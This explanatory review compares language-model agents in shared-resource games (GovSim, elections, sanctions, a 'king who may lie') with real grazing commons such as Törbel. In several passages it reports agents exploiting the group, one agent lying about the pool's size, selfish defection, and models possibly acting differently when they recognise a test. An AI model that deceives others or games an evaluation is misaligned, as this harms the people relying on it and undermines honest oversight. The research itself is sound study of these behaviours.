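Selfish strategies spread in large groups because they earned more than the restrained strategies beside them, even as the group became poorer. Small groups offer some protection. If half the users have collective instructions, a random group of four contains only collective strategies about one time in 16, and such groups can earn enough that others copy them. A random group of 64 almost never contains only collective strategies, so the advantage of universal restraint hardly ever appears.

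The instruction alone didn't determine the outcome. In groups of four, 41% of users ended up with Gemini's selfish strategies, yet the result for the resource stayed close to the best possible. In groups of 64, most users had selfish strategies from Claude or GPT, and the resource largely failed.

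## Leaders, punishment and voting among language-model agents

GovSim's shepherds can argue with an overgrazer, but they can't elect a leader, vote on a rule or fine anyone. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 gave ordinary language models institutions, meaning offices and rules for governing themselves as a group. If an institution saves a resource that the same models would otherwise destroy, the designer may not need better models.

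### Electing a leader who cannot punish

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to GovSim. Most groups had eight agents, all running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and games lasted up to six rounds. The resource held at most 100 units. After each harvest, the remainder grew by a random factor between 1 and 3, whereas in GovSim it always doubles.

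In a group with elections, four of the eight agents are candidates, each instructed to act in character. An altruistic candidate serves the group even if it ends up worse off, a prosocial one aims for a high group reward, an individualistic one looks after itself, and a competitive one tries to do well while the others do badly. Before every harvest, each candidate writes a plan and the other four agents vote. All eight agents read the winning plan before deciding how much to take. The winner sees what each agent took, reports on it (truthfully or not) and opens the discussion, but cannot fine anyone or cap a harvest.

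Across all the models, groups with elected leaders harvested 55% more than leaderless groups and lasted 129% longer. The table shows results for GPT-4o in groups of eight agents that were told to be truthful. A group that takes everything in the first round harvests 100.

| Leader | Total harvest | Rounds survived, out of 6 | Equality (1 = equal shares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
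| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Appointed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| Appointed, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| Appointed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 0.90 |
| Appointed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |

Having a leader does not help by itself, since groups under a competitive leader did slightly worse than groups with no leader. Across the four kinds of appointed leader, the harvest ranged from 101 to 221 depending on the leader's character. Elections beat the average appointed leader, at 167, but not the prosocial one. They help protect a group from a bad leader when it doesn't know its candidates' characters. Voters judged the candidates well. When all four characters stood for office, the altruistic and prosocial candidates together took three to four of the four votes per round, and the competitive candidate often got none.

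Losing candidates stay in the group and keep harvesting. In groups with both a competitive and an altruistic candidate, the competitive one took about 11.5 units a round, nearly twice the sustainable share of 6.25, while the altruistic one took 4.7. This is why groups with elected leaders shared the harvest less equally than groups with an appointed prosocial leader.

The effect was larger in groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4.1. Without a leader, these groups stripped the resource in the first round of every game, but with elections they lasted 5.6 rounds on average.

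Groups with elections differ from leaderless groups in more than the voting rule. Every group with elections includes at least one agent instructed to care about the group, and leaderless groups have none. Agents can also learn from the winning plan how much is safe to take, as they did from the universalization sentence in GovSim. Some of the 55% may therefore come from better instructions or better information.

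### A boss, and a king who can take everything

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one of four agents an advantage over the others. The agents share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds, and each can take up to $30 a round in steps of $3. The remainder doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves. Taking an extra $3 therefore earns the taker $1 but lowers the earnings of all four agents, including the taker, by $0.75 each. The taker gains $0.25 overall, and the group loses $2.

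Borah compared four sets of rules, borrowed from a 2011 laboratory experiment with people. In the first, all four agents are equal. In the second, a "boss" moves last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same $30 limit. In the third, a "king" also moves last and can take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king also tells the others the size of the pool beforehand and may lie about it. Borah tested eleven models, each in five games under each set of rules. The table shows the share of games in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds, for six of the models.

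| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all eleven models, the survival rate fell by 35% with a boss, 73% with a king and 87% with a king who could lie. GPT-4o-mini went from five survivals to five collapses when the only change was that one agent moved last and was called the boss.

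Most of these kings also reduced their own earnings. Suppose the three peasants take $15 each from a full pool, leaving $75. A king who seizes all of it earns 25 and ends the game. A king who takes $15 earns 20, but the pool refills, so the king can earn 20 every round, or 240 over twelve rounds. A selfish but patient king would take everything only in the last round. In games that lasted, kings running on GPT-4o and o3 did something close to this, taking little at first and a large share at the end, so their restraint is weak evidence that they cared about the peasants.

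Borah attributes the collapses to the dominant agent's behaviour rather than faulty reasoning, because the models did well on separate test questions. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable harvest in all 50 questions about harvesting, yet as king it took 96% of what the peasants left, and the pool never lasted beyond the first round. All six models in the table preferred a sustainable plan to an immediate grab in at least 92% of the questions about long-run payoffs. The models could therefore do the arithmetic, but a king who gives up 240 to get 25 has still reasoned badly in the game itself, much as Claude 3 Opus could calculate the river's limit in GovSim and then exceeded it.

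Borah's efficiency measure can also be misleading. A group gets the top score by taking $60 a round, but under these payoffs the collective reward is highest when nobody takes anything. Among equals, GPT-4o's groups earned 1,052 with an efficiency of 81%, while GPT-5's earned 925 with 100%.

### Paying to punish

Punishment creates its own dilemma, because the punisher gives up resources while the whole group benefits. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would punish others despite this. Its simulation, SanctSim, is a public-goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. Each agent has 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common pot. The pot grows by 60%, and the agents sharing it then split it equally. If all seven share one pot, each contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.23 to the contributor.

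Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the group with sanctions can spend extra tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment takes away three. Each agent earns 52 a round if everybody contributes fully and nobody sanctions anyone, and 40 if nobody contributes.

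| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the group with sanctions | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in a 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 43.7 |
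| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 39.8 |

The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than the conventional ones. In one written explanation, o1-mini's stated reason for contributing nothing was that this would maximise its own payoff. But o1-mini and Llama differ in many ways besides reasoning, and o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more.

Its earnings fell at the same time. All the medium-effort agents joined the group with sanctions, where their contributions alone would have earned each about 46.6 tokens a round. Punishment reduced this to 41.5. Each token spent on punishment destroys four, the punisher's one and three of the target's, whereas a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. People in the 2006 experiment punished more often than they rewarded, but every model did the opposite.

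Every game let the models join a group with sanctions, so the study shows which models choose that group and how they use the sanctions. Measuring how much sanctions raise contributions would require a comparison with games that don't offer them.

### Voting on a limit

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) combines punishment with copying successful agents and voting on rules. Ten agents fish a lake for up to 50 rounds, and each needs a fixed amount of fish to stay alive. They choose how hard to fish, on a scale from 0 to 1, without knowing the formula that turns effort into fish. Each agent can see the others' effort and earnings, copy those who are doing well, and punish a neighbour by deducting earnings. Each agent also proposes a rule for the village, the group votes, and everyone reads the winning rule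 before fishing again.

In published examples from a lake with fast-growing stock, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents and groups of GPT-4o agents both began with a rule favouring full effort. The DeepSeek groups had lowered the rule's effort level to 0.6 by round 10, while the GPT-4o groups took until round 30 to do so. DeepSeek groups often lasted all 50 rounds, but GPT-4o groups usually ended near round 30.

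Gupta and colleagues then removed copying, voting or both for three models: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Groups lasted an average of 27.1 rounds with voting alone, 17.6 with copying alone and 16.2 with neither. Voting alone sometimes worked better than voting and copying together, especially when the agents started out selfish. Copying the agent with the biggest current catch can spread overfishing, because that agent may be the one emptying the lake.

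Voting helped some models more than others. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while the other two models' groups lasted 32.3. The agents also have to propose the limits they vote on, so agents that propose a poor limit will vote for one.

Punishment was available in all these comparisons, so they don't show its effect. It also may have cost the punisher nothing, since the published parameters set that cost at zero. The direct test of punishment used simple agents that follow fixed formulas. When Gupta and colleagues disabled punishment after round 15, those agents depleted the lake sooner.

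A short survival time can result from too much restraint as well as too little, because a game also ends when one agent starves. Some groups of smaller models that started out altruistic caught too little to live on.

### Cooperating when it pays less

A shepherd who grazes ten flocks in GovSim may only be protecting its own future income. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, looked for cooperation that self-interest can't explain. In the main experiments with their simulation, MoralSim, a language model plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma or a two-player public-goods game against an opponent that always cooperates or always defects. The opponent never reacts, so cooperating costs the model money and brings nothing back. (The model doesn't know this at the start, so it may cooperate early on to win the opponent over.)

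Backmann and colleagues compared a neutral version of each game with three stories in which the cooperative choice was also the ethical one, but the selfish choice still had a higher payoff. The stories were about reporting earnings honestly to a business partner, protecting users' privacy, and manufacturing a household cleaning product without harming the environment.

| Model | Cooperation, neutral version | Cooperation, ethical stories |
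|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20% | 49% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% |

All nine models cooperated more when the story gave them an ethical reason, but none did so consistently. The two lowest-ranked models are reasoning models, but so is o3-mini, which ranks in the middle. The results suggest that models weigh something besides payoffs, and that this depends heavily on how the prompt describes the choice. Models may show less restraint when the prompt describes the pasture only in hectares and dollars than when it puts the same pasture in a story about a neighbour's livelihood.

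### Four agents that drain their own reserve

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, gave agents no institutions. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 produce surplus electricity by day and need 10 kilowatt-hours each at night. After using their own surplus, they together need 11 kilowatt-hours a night from a shared reserve. The reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours and, like MASTOC's grass, refills fastest when it is half full. Each agent is told to keep its own power on for the whole game. The agents can't communicate or see what the others take.

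The experimenters varied only how fast the reserve refilled. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was on average over 24 rounds, counting only shortfalls.

| Demand compared with the fastest possible refill | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Equal | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10% higher | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 20% higher | 39% | 46% | 58% |

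At the highest level of scarcity, the agents effectively emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 games. An empty reserve doesn't refill by itself, so they spent the later rounds buying power from the grid, which they had been instructed to limit. If we ignore wear on the reserve, they could have kept it half full by each drawing about 0.46 kilowatt-hours less a night, under 5% of what they used.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain the loss. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how selfish agents with a consistent long-term plan would behave. Agents that valued each round 5% less than the one before would have preserved the reserve at every level of scarcity. With a 10% discount, they would have drained it about as badly as the models did. The models' behavior matched that of impatient agents, but it could equally have come from poor planning, a misunderstanding of the refill or a failure to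 coordinate.

High reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall from 46% to 10%, but the changes for GPT and Grok were small enough to be chance. The study shows that these agents lacked something they needed, but it tested no remedy, so it doesn't show that an institution would have supplied it.

### Better rules or better agents

The 2026 position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that safety researchers should evaluate the "model-in-institution" and not only the model. It holds that an institution has to make sanctions understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, but it does not call for more punishment. Punishment among the o3-mini agents wiped out much of what they had gained by contributing, which is a good argument for making sanctions proportionate and reversible.

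*Institutional AI* (2026) makes the related argument that training a single model may have limited effect on what it does as an agent, so designers should also work on agents' roles, incentives and accountability, and on what others can observe of them. In November, *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) called for systematic comparisons of institutions, with people keeping authority over the goals.

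Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, prove that if a contract can't distinguish all the circumstances that matter, some welfare is lost that no common set of rules can recover. For example, a grazing limit that is the same in wet and dry years will be wrong in at least one of them. A herder who cares about the neighbours can hold back in the dry year without a rule. Huang and colleagues conclude that a group also needs agents that give weight to others' welfare. The elections also suggest this, since the same office produced both the best and worst results in GPT-4o's groups.

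The main alternative to the institutional view is that models mostly need to reason better. In GovSim, models that answered questions about the pasture well also kept it alive longer, and adding one sentence about the sustainable limit saved many groups from collapse. The evidence against this view comes mostly from games with different incentives. A GovSim shepherd earns far more when the whole group shows restraint, so better reasoning can lead even a selfish shepherd to hold back. In SanctSim, a contributor gets back less than a quarter of each token it gives, so careful selfish reasoning favours giving nothing unless sanctions change the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defect in one-off dilemmas whether or not they reason first. Better reasoning should therefore be enough when restraint benefits the agent that shows it, but otherwise agents need different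 rules or motives.

An experiment could test whether reasoning substitutes for rules by running the same model on the same pasture at low and high reasoning effort, with and without an institution. If high-effort groups without the institution did as well as low-effort groups with it, reasoning would be substituting for rules. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied reasoning effort and Faulkner and colleagues added leaders, but neither study did both, and their games differ too much to combine the results.

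Repeating the comparison with a final month that everyone knows about would make it more informative. In that month, a selfish shepherd has no future income to protect, so reasoning gives it no cause to hold back, but a fine still would. Restraint in that month would benefit the group only if the experimenters counted the grass left at the end as part of the collective reward.

The elections need a different control. Experimenters could give the winning plan to leaderless groups of the same agents as an anonymous notice, without a vote. If the notice worked as well as the leader, the groups had lacked information. If agents followed the plan only when it came from someone they had elected, the improvement would be due to the election itself.

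## Real grazing commons compared with the test

Swiss villagers voted on grazing limits, appointed officials and fined overgrazers centuries before researchers gave language models similar powers. Some of the villagers' shared pastures are still productive, although Hardin argued that sharing a pasture leads to its ruin. Who may use the land and who makes the rules explain much of the difference, and most versions of the test fix both in advance.

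### Open to all, or owned in common

Hardin imagined an open-access pasture, where nobody can keep a newcomer out and no rule limits how many animals anyone brings. If the pasture is common property instead, a defined group controls the land and makes rules for it. The grass is called a "common-pool resource" whoever owns it. The anthropologist Robert Netting wrote in *Unequal Commoners* that European community grazing lands were never open access and lasted for centuries without apparent damage.

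In the sheep game, two selfish farmers still get 93% of the best collective reward, but under open access new farmers keep arriving until a sheep is worth nothing. Closing the pasture to newcomers prevents that, but it doesn't remove the dilemma. In 1483, 22 residents of the Swiss village of Törbel formed an association to regulate their common land. If 22 selfish farmers shared the pasture in the sheep game and nobody else could enter, they would graze about 29.3 sheep in total and earn only 38% of the best possible reward, so they would still need to limit their own herds.

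The usual test closes the pasture to outsiders but sets no limit on grazing. In GovSim, for example, five shepherds share the pasture only with each other, and at the start they have no agreement about how to use it.

### Five centuries on the alp

Törbel has about 600 people. Its cows spend the summer on the alp, a communal pasture above 2,000 metres. Netting (1976), in *What Alpine Peasants Have in Common*, traced the rules through the village archives. The agreement of 1483 kept outsiders off the alp, even if they bought land in the village, and let the existing members decide whether to admit anyone. A rule from 1517 said that no citizen could send more cows to the alp than he could feed through the winter. The village was still enforcing that rule when Netting did his research.

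A family could send only as many cows to the alp as it could feed through the winter, and winter hay came mostly from private meadows. The rule also stopped people from buying cattle in spring, fattening them on the common grass and selling them in autumn. It was only a rough limit, though, because it tied the size of the summer herd to the hay crop rather than to the grass on the alp.

Checking takes little effort. Ostrom (1990) explains in *Governing the Commons* that the villagers count the cows as soon as the animals reach the herdsmen, because each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on how many cows it sent. A family that hid a cow from the count would presumably lose that cow's cheese. The owners also walk up on Sundays to look at their animals, and poor grass soon becomes apparent because the cows give less milk.

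In Törbel, a local official fined anyone who exceeded the limit and kept half the money. The official therefore had a financial reason to catch offenders, whereas punishers in SanctSim had to pay to punish. Netting describes the fines as severe but gives no amounts.

The villagers shared the alp even though they were familiar with private property, having owned their meadows, gardens and vineyards individually for at least as long. Netting argues that the alp suits common ownership because it yields little per hectare, no single part of it can feed the cows continuously, and the best grazing moves around. Dividing it would have required expensive fences and more herders. With a common herd, a handful of men could tend the cows and make the cheese while everyone else brought in the hay.

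According to Ostrom, the land has kept its productivity for centuries. But late marriage and emigration also limited the pressure on the land, and we can't infer from the village's success how well excluded people fared. In some other Swiss communities, underprivileged residents had little or no right to use the commons. A test that adds up the members' rewards would leave those people out, much as the colluding refineries' joint profit left out the permit seller.

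### What the lasting commons had in common

Ostrom compared Törbel with mountain commons in Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest institutions were more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000. She had hoped to find specific rules that led to success, but the rules varied too much among the successful groups. Across a larger collection of cases, she and her colleagues recorded 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could do. Ostrom therefore looked for more general patterns and identified eight design principles.

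| Design principle | What Törbel did |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries for the resource and its users | Restricted grazing to citizens and recorded the borders of the common land |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs in line with benefits | Tied cow numbers to winter feed, and usually maintenance work to cow numbers |
| Users help to make and change the rules | Let all citizens vote on village statutes |
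| Monitors are users or answer to them | Relied on a local official and on owners' visits |
| Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders | Fined offenders, though Netting mentions no rising scale |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Included dispute settlement in a code of 1531 |
| Governments accept the users' right to make rules | Made most decisions about its own resources |
| Larger systems have several layers of organisation | Managed the alp through an association within the village, under the canton and the Swiss state |

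The fines in Ostrom's cases were rarely more than a small fraction of what a person could gain by breaking the rules, so they are unlikely to have kept people honest on their own. Among the ten herders with a full pasture, a fine of 0.1 would not deter a selfish owner who gains 0.8 from an extra cow, even if the owner was certain to be caught. Ostrom argues that commitment and monitoring support each other. People will keep to a limit if they can see that others do, and by checking their neighbours they also learn whether their own restraint is worthwhile.

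Ostrom and colleagues also found no group that used the "grim trigger", a strategy common in game theory in which everybody stops cooperating for good after a single breach. Instead, users punished the offender and kept cooperating.

Ostrom chose these cases because they had lasted, so they don't show how often groups of herders succeed. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed more than 100 later studies and found that about two thirds supported her principles. Ostrom reports that overgrazing is rare on Swiss alps, and that some of the exceptions were pastures that several villages used without any rules that applied to all the villages.

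### People also fail the bare test

Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker tested how people behave without these institutions in a laboratory experiment. Eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid less per token as the group invested more in it. At equilibrium, selfish players would together invest 64 tokens in the resource, but the group would earn considerably more if it invested only 36. When the players couldn't communicate, they invested more than 64.

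Players did much better once they could talk face to face, although nothing forced them to keep their promises. When they could pay to fine each other but not talk, they imposed so many fines that the cost outweighed the benefit, as happened with the o3-mini agents in SanctSim. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines earned 90% of the best possible amount, even after paying for the fines.

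The economist Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues ran a similar game with villagers in Colombia who used local forests. Players in five villages could talk and had no formal rule, while in five others the experimenters limited time spent in the forest, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. Players under the limit took more than those who could talk.

So an agent that overgrazes a pasture without institutions may be doing no worse than a person would. Its failure doesn't show that it would break the rules at Törbel. If a group of agents does well without institutions, it has succeeded where people often fail.

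### When the grass has its own dynamics

The test usually assumes that selfish herders graze too much. *Grazing games* (Crépin and Lindahl, 2009) shows that this depends partly on how the grass grows. In the model, each farmer chooses a herd size over time to maximise profit, while livestock and grass affect each other. In the 2005 version, Crépin and Lindahl first treated the grass as a fixed input and got the usual result: selfish farmers kept more cattle than cooperating ones. When they included how the grassland changes over time, this result held only in some cases. Sometimes the tragedy of the commons was worse than usual, and sometimes farmers who didn't cooperate used the grassland too little.

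Crépin and Lindahl studied two kinds of grassland. In one, the growth rate depends on how much grass there is, which dampens the effect of grazing. In the other, the growth rate is constant and nothing dampens that effect. The farmers use open-loop strategies, meaning that each farmer chooses a full plan at the start and doesn't revise it when the others change their herds. GovSim's shepherds decide again every month, so the results don't apply directly to them.

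An experimenter can't assume that keeping fewer animals is better for the group. If selfish herders already keep too few, cutting herds moves the group further from the social optimum. The number of animals alone can also mislead. On MASTOC's growth curve, grass regrows equally fast when it covers four fifths of the pasture and when it covers only one fifth, so the same small herd could be living on a pasture that its owners are underusing or on one that they ruined earlier.

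Rainfall also changes the optimum. In *The effect of climate variations on the dynamics of pasture-livestock interactions*, Brekke and colleagues (2007) let the number of animals the pasture can support vary with rainfall. A herder in such a model has to judge whether the pasture is thin because of a dry year or because of too many cows. GovSim's shepherds never face this problem because their grass always doubles up to the same limit.

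### Cooperation after a crisis

Rasch, Heckelei and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperation and collapse in a communal livestock production SES model*, gave each simulated herding household the characteristics of a real one surveyed in South Africa. (SES stands for socio-ecological system.) The simulated households can follow a local norm that indirectly affects how many animals they keep, and they can sanction others for breaking it. When cooperative households did both, the livestock population was less likely to crash.

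But cooperation emerged only during ecological crises, which disrupted households' existing behaviour and gave them an opportunity to start cooperating. Cooperation could then sustain itself. This can't happen in MASTOC, because its herders keep the same dispositions throughout a run. It can't happen after a collapse in GovSim either, because a collapsed pasture never recovers.

The language-model agents with the shared energy reserve did the opposite and overused it more as it became scarcer. They couldn't talk, see what the others took or punish anyone, so they had no way to organise when scarcity gave them a reason to. That may explain the different result, but the two models differ in too many other ways to show that it does.

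Rasch and colleagues also found that making the households more alike changed the results. Experiments in which every shepherd is a copy of the same language model may therefore give results that don't hold for more varied groups.

In *Resilience, collapse and reorganization of a rangeland socio-ecological system in South Africa* (2016), Rasch tested how a village in Thaba Nchu copes with shocks. The village raises beef cattle on shared land in a former homeland, one of the territories that the apartheid government set aside for Black South Africans. It withstood drought and a change in subsidies, but not the loss of social ties. A basic income grant helped poorer households compete with richer ones without endangering the system as a whole. Livestock also provide the villagers with status, food and savings, so the herd's sale value doesn't fully measure what its owners want.

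These results come from a simulation. The survey makes the simulated households more realistic, but real villagers might still start to cooperate at a different point.

### What the usual versions leave out

Other models already include many of the features missing from the simplest tests, though no single version has them all.

| Missing feature | Does an existing version include it? |
|---|---|
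| Unequal herds | Yes. MASTOC has runs that start with 5, 15 and 25 cows, and the South African model uses surveyed households. |
| Weather | Yes. Brekke and colleagues vary the rainfall. Faulkner and colleagues' election experiments use random regrowth, though without real weather. |
| Exit | Not in the sheep game, MASTOC, Commons Harvest or GovSim. Agents in SanctSim can change groups, but it is a public-goods game. |
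| History | Partly. MASTOC's herders respond to earlier decisions, and the South African households start with the differences found in the survey. |
| Outside markets | Partly. The agents with the energy reserve can buy power from the grid, and Rasch's model includes outside subsidies. |
| Making the rules | Partly. Gupta and colleagues' agents vote on fishing rules, but they don't decide who belongs to the village. |

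The most serious omission for artificial agents may be the option to leave, since their owners can move them to another task. Suppose a GovSim shepherd who stays all year would bring ten flocks a month and earn $120,000. If the other four shepherds bring ten each in the first month, this one could instead bring 60, earn $60,000 at once and leave the land bare. It would then earn more by leaving if it could make more than about $5,450 a month elsewhere for the remaining eleven months, little more than half its monthly income from the pasture. Emigration eased the pressure on land at Törbel, but being able to leave can also weaken a herder's reason to protect the land.

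If the test included every missing feature, such as drought, unequal herds, changing prices and elections, the experimenter would have trouble finding out why a group failed.

### Measuring the agents instead

Cecilia Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that more experiments with the prisoner's dilemma or the tragedy of the commons are unlikely to tell us how advanced agents will behave in the real world. The foundation funds research on cooperation among AI systems. Tilli gives four reasons:

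- The games are too simple for their results to carry over to complex settings, while complex games make it hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
- Language models respond strongly to wording, and they have probably met the classic games in their training data.
- Current models don't pursue goals very consistently, so apparent cooperation may be incompetence.
- Models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

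The pasture experiments support the second reason especially well. Claude 3 Opus, for example, usually preserved GovSim's pasture but always destroyed the river. The third reason has weakened as models have improved. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defect in one-off dilemmas, which looks more like the pursuit of points than confusion. But incompetence can still be mistaken for restraint, as the untrained agents in Commons Harvest showed.

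Tilli proposes that researchers break cooperation down into properties of individual agents, such as altruism, trustworthiness, willingness to punish rule-breakers, and how heavily an agent discounts the future. They would study how each property affects groups, and separately measure how much of it a given agent has. Testing one property with many tasks would make the result depend less on the wording of any one task, and some of the tasks could be harder to recognise as tests.

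An agent's ability to do something is also different from its tendency to do it. A model may be able to deceive its neighbours but rarely do so, or be able to calculate a fair share of the grass but ignore it. No property on Tilli's list is simply good or bad, because its effect depends on the agent's other properties and on where people use the agent.

This dependence is also a problem for the proposal. In MASTOC, strengthening one disposition sometimes helped the pasture and sometimes hurt it, depending on the mix of the other six. Measuring seven properties separately might therefore fail to predict what a group would do. Tilli acknowledges that the properties overlap, that an agent may show a property in some groups but not in others, and that a badly chosen definition could undermine earlier results.

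The best argument for keeping the simple games is that their optimum is known, so an experimenter can calculate how far any group falls short of it. Nobody can do that for Törbel. Ostrom strongly doubted that the long-lived commons had reached the best possible solution, and thought it would be extremely difficult to measure how close they came. Five centuries of grazing show that the villagers didn't destroy the alp, but they don't show whether it could have supported more cows.

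Although knowing the optimum of a simple game doesn't make its results carry over to real settings, it does make the game useful for checking predictions about agents. Tilli accepts this use of simulations. In the energy reserve game, patient selfish agents would preserve the reserve, while impatient ones would drain it when it is scarce. Researchers could measure how much a model discounts future rewards on unrelated tasks, predict what four copies of it would do with the reserve, and then run the game. If a model that had seemed patient drained the reserve, they would know to look for another cause, such as the model misunderstanding how the reserve refills.
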